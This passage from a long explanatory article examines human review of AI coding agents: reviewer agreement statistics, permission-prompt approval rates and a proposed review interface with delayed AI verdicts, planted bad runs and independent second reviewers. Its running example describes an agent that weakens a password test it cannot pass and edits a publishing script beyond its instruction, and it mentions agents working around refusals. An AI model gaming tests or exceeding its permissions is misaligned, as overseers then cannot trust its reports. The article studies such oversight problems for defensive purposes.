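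One of the researchers reviewed 90 runs with the labels visible. For 67 runs, the reviewer confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question separately. The record of a one-step confirmation is the same whether the reviewer checked every label or none. The reviewer agreed with the label for correct answers 67 times out of 67, always through a one-step confirmation. The label seems reliable, but the evidence for that comes from two other people, who judged 40 randomly chosen runs without seeing any labels and whose judgments matched it every time.

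The label for re-checking agreed with the reviewer on 67 of 81 runs. The matching totals suggest that these 67 were also the one-step confirmations. If so, the reviewer disagreed with the label in all 14 cases where they answered the question separately, and a run counted as an agreement unless the reviewer made an effort to object. That wouldn't mean the label was usually wrong, since a reviewer may answer separately only when something needs correcting.

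Agreement on 67 of 81 runs (83%) is also less impressive than it sounds. The table, calculated from the published totals, shows how the answers split.

| | Reviewer: agent re-checked | Reviewer: agent did not |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: agent re-checked | 4 | 12 |
| Detector: agent did not | 2 | 63 |

Most of the agreement is about runs where nothing happened. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

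κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The detector marked 16 runs as "re-checked" and the reviewer marked 6. If their labels were unrelated, they would agree on "re-checked" in about 1.5% of runs and on "did not" in about 74.3%, so p_e is 75.8%. Kappa is then (82.7 − 75.8) / (100 − 75.8), or 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A useless detector that marked every run as "did not" would agree with the reviewer on 75 of the 81 runs, or 93%, but its kappa would be 0.

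The reviewer accepted only 4 of the 16 re-checks the detector reported, mainly because the detector treats any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent is stuck in a loop. People also find this behaviour hard to judge. The two who worked without labels agreed on 30 of 40 runs, which again gives a kappa of 0.29.

Careful reviewers can have a low kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, even when they agree on most decisions. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026), two university staff each reviewed the same 507 findings that an agent had gathered about researchers' careers. They opened the source of each finding and couldn't see each other's ratings. They agreed on whether to keep or reject 445 findings (88%), but kappa was only 0.43 because both kept most findings and would often have agreed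 by chance.

A high kappa doesn't establish accuracy either. If two reviewers copy the same wrong labels from the screen, their kappa is 1.

### When output doubles and reviewers run short

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its developers the goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. By April 2026, active developers were each submitting about 44 a month, up from 21. (The researchers' main estimate of the effect of AI itself is smaller, about 1.5 times.)

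The company's pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

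The number of pull requests tripled, so people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many as before, even though the share they commented on fell from 39% to 21%. But the number with no human review rose about ninefold, because their share also grew, from 11% to 32%.

Reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. Among pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. A shortage of reviewers explains the decline better than complacency about AI does.

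The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence about hidden faults, because someone has to notice a fault before reversing or repairing it, and people were now reading a smaller share of the code. If an agent weakened a password test, neither measure would change until somebody noticed. The study also had no similar company without AI for comparison.

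*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests in open-source AI-related projects. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI use. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may explain it. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, however, most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without any explicit review.

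### What a 97% approval rate means

Coding agents such as Claude Code can ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic concludes that many users approve by reflex and uses the figure to argue for replacing most prompts with an automatic check.

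A high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve requests without careful review, though they may well do so. Suppose users should refuse 1% of requests. A careful user who refuses 95% of the bad requests and 2% of the harmless ones approves about 97% overall. A user who refuses 3% of requests at random also approves 97%, but catches only 3% of the bad ones on average.

The 97% rate also leaves out actions that never produce a prompt. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The actions that do produce a prompt could be riskier or safer than those that don't.

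Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do push back on some things. However, rejecting a plan may just be a way to ask for a different one, and plans are usually easier to understand than commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 31 of them the prompt had not made clear what the command would do. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, so even a user who reads every prompt could approve it, which permits whatever code the file contains.

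Refusing can also seem pointless. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set.

Some users may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes usage data in which new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, on about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. The data doesn't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

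Better evidence of careless approval comes from a test in which Anthropic slipped in a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it, although they weren't working on their own projects.

### What oversight takes beyond the screen

Logs record what people click in a tool, but people do much of their checking elsewhere. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to examine three ways of overseeing an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring the work as it happens, and steering the agent.

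They argue that effective oversight needs four things, which the flagged coding run illustrates. The reviewer needs to know enough about the agent to suspect that it might weaken a test it can't pass. The reviewer also needs to see what the agent did, including its edit to the script that publishes software to customers. Finally, the reviewer needs enough control to stop the agent or undo the edit, and needs to act before the script runs. A better trace mainly helps the reviewer see what the agent did. If the script has already run, or only another team can stop it, the reviewer may understand the problem and still be unable to prevent the harm.

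Passi and Singh therefore want the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility for oversight instead of leaving it to each user. Their fieldwork can reveal needs that wouldn't appear in a log, but it comes from one laboratory and doesn't measure how much each of the four reduces harm.

Singh's related series, *AI in Science*, follows scientists through lab meetings, troubleshooting sessions and arguments over validation as they decide what to trust. Such discussions make review logs harder to interpret. A ten-second approval may come from someone who never looked at the result, or from someone whose team spent an hour discussing it that morning.

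## Designing a review interface from these findings

A team applying these findings could start with the opening case, in which a reviewer has five minutes to judge four hours of an agent's work. Nobody has tested a complete interface based on these findings, so each design choice rests on evidence about one part of the interface.

### Filling the queue

Suppose a reviewer has 500 minutes a week, enough for 100 runs. A queue of only flagged runs would contain the most bad ones, about 7.6 at the earlier rates, but the reviewer would not see what the detector misses. The team could instead assign 88 flagged runs, ten random runs that the detector passed, and ten minutes with the actions that most distinguish one group of runs from another. The reviewer would then see about one fewer bad run a week.

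Reviewing ten random unflagged runs a week covers 300 in 30 weeks. If none of them is bad, probably no more than 1% of unflagged runs are. The count would have to restart with a new AI model. The case for reviewing distinctive actions is weaker because Zhong and colleagues did not test their tool with ordinary reviewers, so the ten minutes spent on these actions are a trial.

The queue should mix flagged and random runs without labelling them. Otherwise, it would reveal the AI judge's verdict, which the screen is meant to hide. Reviewers will still guess that most runs were flagged, but they won't know what the judge suspected.

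### What appears first

The first screen shows the agent's instruction and a few facts that software has worked out by comparing files and rerunning tests:

- The agent removed one check, that the software refuses to start without a password.
- The original test fails on the finished code.
- The agent changed one file outside the settings folder, the script that publishes the software.

The screen shows the changed lines beside each fact, and shows the agent's final report and the AI judge's verdict later. Jain and colleagues provide moderate support for this order. Their support is stronger for the claim that verdicts mislead people than for the claim that seeing evidence without a verdict helps them. Preparing the screen takes computer time but very little of the reviewer's time.

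If the AI judge chose which facts to show the reviewer, its choices would reveal what it had flagged as suspicious. Fixed rules should therefore choose the facts, and the interface should show them in the same order for every run. But rules miss problems nobody wrote a rule for, so the reviewer also needs a search box and the full transcript.

### When to reveal the verdict

After looking at the evidence, the reviewer answers "accept", "send back" or "unsure". In *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, human reviewers answer "Unsure" whenever the record does not settle a question. They also judge each action by the information and policy the agent had at the time, so they do not blame the agent for something it could not have known.

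The interface then reveals the flag and the step that the AI judge cited. In experiments, answering first reduces the influence of wrong advice, but results differ on how much reviewers revise their answers after seeing the advice. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists almost never changed their answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had first made their own numerical estimates moved about halfway to the AI's, and the AI's advice seemed to influence them more under time pressure. This difference may be because people can adjust a number slightly but can only keep or reverse a yes-or-no answer. Because reviewers may either ignore a verdict or give in to it, the interface should ask whether the cited step changes their answer, and require them to open that step before they finish.

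A delayed flag saves the reviewer less effort, since they can't go straight to the suspicious test. That tradeoff is reasonable for a finished run, but if the agent is still working and about to publish the software, the flag should appear immediately.

### Linking summaries to the record

Reviewers can open a summary after they give their first answer. Each sentence in the summary has a label showing whether it comes from a file, a command's output or the agent's own words, with the exact passage beside it and a link to the step. The interface groups statements that share a source, so that reviewers don't treat the agent's commentary and final report as independent evidence. Studies provide fair evidence that links and better layouts help people look things up faster, but little evidence that they help people catch more bad runs.

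Faster navigation can even make reviews shallower, because people may leave each transcript sooner. Agarwaal and colleagues guard against this in their advertising tool by blocking submission until nearly all of the ad has played and the reviewer has answered every required question. A reviewer with five minutes can't replay a four-hour run but can answer a few required questions. For this run, the questions would include whether the remaining tests still cover the password and whether the agent had permission to change each file. Required questions are a modest safeguard, because people can click through them without thinking.

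### Showing what is missing

The next part of the screen lists requirements and assumptions, with the unresolved ones at the top.

| Requirement or assumption | Evidence in the record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The tests check what they checked before | One check is gone | Contradicted |
| The new system supplies a password | A search of three files found none | Not found |
| The agent may change the publishing script | The instruction does not mention it | Not found |
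| Every test passes | All passed after the last edit | Supported |

Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggested highlighting unverified requirements and putting the most important assumptions first. Two also worried that a very short list of assumptions meant the overview had left something out. Because the overview may be incomplete, reviewers should be able to add their own rows.

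The evidence for such a list is weak, and in the last of those studies the list seemed to make people more confident in the errors they missed. The table therefore has no green check marks and puts supported rows at the bottom, although nobody has tested whether plain words are less reassuring than check marks.

Context creates a similar problem, since reviewers feel lost without the agent's process but become less vigilant when it looks reasonable. A plain timeline could show where each piece of evidence occurred without explaining why the steps made sense. Paths the agent rejected can go behind a link beside the relevant row, labelled as the agent's own notes. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, the interface linked requirements directly to the steps, and fewer participants justified a wrong approval by calling the process reasonable. The participants and tasks had also changed,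 so linking requirements to steps may not be the reason.

### Keeping rival explanations open

In most reviews, the reviewer doesn't need to establish why an agent did something. The reviewer should send this run back whether the agent misread its instruction or cheated. The interface opens a comparison of possible explanations only when the reviewer wants to report misconduct or approve a run despite a contradicted requirement.

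The comparison has a row each for honest repair, misreading and cheating, plus a blank row for another explanation. It shows how each piece of evidence bears on all three explanations, but does not tally the evidence for and against each one. It prompts the reviewer for one check that would distinguish between the explanations, such as a wider search for an automatic password. Trials of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses found no clear gain in accuracy, so the comparison is worth a few minutes on only a few runs.

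### Keeping the second reviewer independent

A second reviewer checks about ten of the week's approvals, mostly runs with a contradicted or missing requirement, plus a few chosen at random. The first reviewer's low confidence is a poor basis for choosing them, because in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who missed defects were usually confident.

The second reviewer starts from the same first screen and sees neither the first reviewer's answer nor the AI judge's finding. *SecondChance* likewise has its reviewers work alone until both have answered. The same rule should apply to a second AI judge. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, a score left in the metadata from a previous round was enough to sway later judges, so software has to remove such scores before passing a run on.

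Approval should require both reviewers to approve the run. If each independently catches 40% of bad runs, at least one of them will object to 64%, far more than a majority vote of three reviewers would catch. False alarms would also rise, from 4% to nearly 8%. The gain in detection would be smaller in practice because people tend to miss the same difficult faults.

In Agarwaal and colleagues' records of scenes that several people reviewed, 26 of the 29 product problems that the AI judge had not flagged were each marked by only one person, compared with 30 of the 260 it had flagged. Some of those lone marks may have been false alarms, but a majority vote would have discarded any real problems along with them.

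### Planting bad runs

Planting four bad runs a week would raise the share of bad runs in this queue from about 7% to 10%. The planted runs should be recordings of several kinds of real misconduct, since the benefit of planting one kind may not extend to others. Reviewers should learn the correct answer immediately after judging each one. The evidence for planting bad runs comes mainly from research on visual search and airport screening.

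Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that managers may use such monitoring to judge employees' performance. Four runs a week are too few to judge performance, because collecting 50 results takes about 12 weeks, and even then a measured catch rate of 40% would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

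### What the design costs

The table estimates the extra time for one week's queue.

| Part of the design | Extra minutes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge's findings on 88 runs | 106 | Ad reviews took 4.1 minutes with findings and 2.9 without |
| Second reviewer for ten runs | 50 | Five minutes each |
| Four planted runs | 20 | Five minutes each |
| Comparing explanations in five runs | 15 | A guess of three minutes each |
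| First answer, links and requirements | About 0 | No clear slowdown in small studies |

The design adds 191 minutes to the original 500, an increase of 38%. If it raised detection from 40% to 55%, reviewers would catch 37.5% more bad runs among those they examined. Because of the extra time, though, they would catch about as many per hour as before. The team would have better grounds for each approval but a longer backlog.

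A team short on time could make the AI judge stricter so that it produces fewer findings to read, but the judge may then miss more defects. Agarwaal and colleagues found that at a stricter setting, 71% of their product judge's flags were right, but it caught only 15 of 29 defective scenes, compared with 26 at the setting they used.

### Designing around the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues' August 2026 position paper argues that developers should give the needs of human overseers as much weight as an agent's capability. They say that current practice puts capability first, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who rely on AI get less practice at the work they are supposed to check, and long stretches of approving make them less attentive. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

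Many of their remedies match this design, including having reviewers answer before they see the AI's recommendation, planting errors and auditing summaries against the raw logs. They add that an interface can't prevent fatigue or make up for missing skills. Organisations also need to give reviewers breaks, rotate them between tasks and choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. In the opening case, a developer waiting for the migration to finish should not be the only reviewer.

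The claim that oversight itself erodes skill is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. It comes from research on other kinds of automation, developers' own reports and early work on people writing essays with AI, rather than studies that followed reviewers of agents over months. Jain and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, at least over a short period. Unaided raters were right on 75.1% of sentences in the first wave and 82.7% in a later one, when the pool had more practice. Weaker raters dropping out may explain the improvement, but practice at checking may also maintain skill when people do the work themselves.

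Quoted evidence no longer clearly helped practised raters, and verdicts still harmed them, so neither beginners nor experienced reviewers should see a verdict first, and experienced reviewers should be able to hide the selected facts. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, so reviewers could read two of the ten random runs each week from the raw transcript, with only a search box. Each of these would take 15 minutes, adding 20 minutes to the week's reviewing, and would also provide independent labels for measuring the AI judge.

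### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act also requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, including their interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes as trusting AI outputs too much.

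These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, because standards and national authorities were late. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the rules start on 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also lists August 2028 as the last main milestone. The rules would cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not one that changes a company's software settings.

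The source labels and the table of requirements would help people interpret an agent's output. Automation bias is harder to address, because awareness may not change behaviour. Jain and colleagues warned raters in several places that the AI's summary and evidence could mislead them, but raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts still relied on it too much. A company might therefore argue that a warning satisfies the article even if it has no effect on judgments. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Delaying the verdict would change the design rather than rely on a warning.

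The interface would still not let the reviewer stop the system, because the reviewer sees the run only after it has finished. To make that possible, the agent would also have to pause for permission before steps that are hard to undo, such as running the publishing script. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The design similarly requires both people to approve when there is a second review.

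### How to test it

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most oversight research is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. A better test would randomly assign reviewers to this interface or to the raw transcript with a search box, and give both groups five minutes per run. Reviewers should use their assigned display for about four weeks before the test, because benefits seen in beginners may disappear. They should also know the subject, since *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* leaves open whether experts would resist an AI's suggestions better than its crowd workers did.

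The runs should include at least 20 different faults from real misconduct, because some faults are much harder to catch than others. The good runs should include honest failures as well as successes. The main outcome is the share of bad runs that reviewers catch, but the false-alarm rate matters just as much. If detection rose from 40% to 55% while false alarms rose from 4% to 8%, sensitivity (d′) would stay at about 1.5, so the interface would only have made reviewers more suspicious. The test should also record review time and how confident reviewers are in the bad runs they approve.

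Detection of 40% is a reasonable starting point because Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 39% of silent defects. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55% at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgments of bad runs needed for each display is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.40 and p₂ = 0.55, n is about 170. This assumes the judgments are independent, but one person's judgments tend to be alike. If each reviewer judges m bad runs and the correlation between those judgments is ρ, n must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five bad runs per reviewer and a correlation of 0.2, each display needs 306 judgments, or about 61 reviewers.

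The reviewer time needed depends mostly on how common bad runs are. If 10% of runs are bad, as in the queue with planted runs, each reviewer has to read 50 runs to see five bad ones, and the 122 reviewers need about 500 hours in total. If only 1% are bad, they need about 5,000 hours. A team could run the main test at 10% and then use planted runs in everyday work to check whether detection falls when bad runs are rarer.
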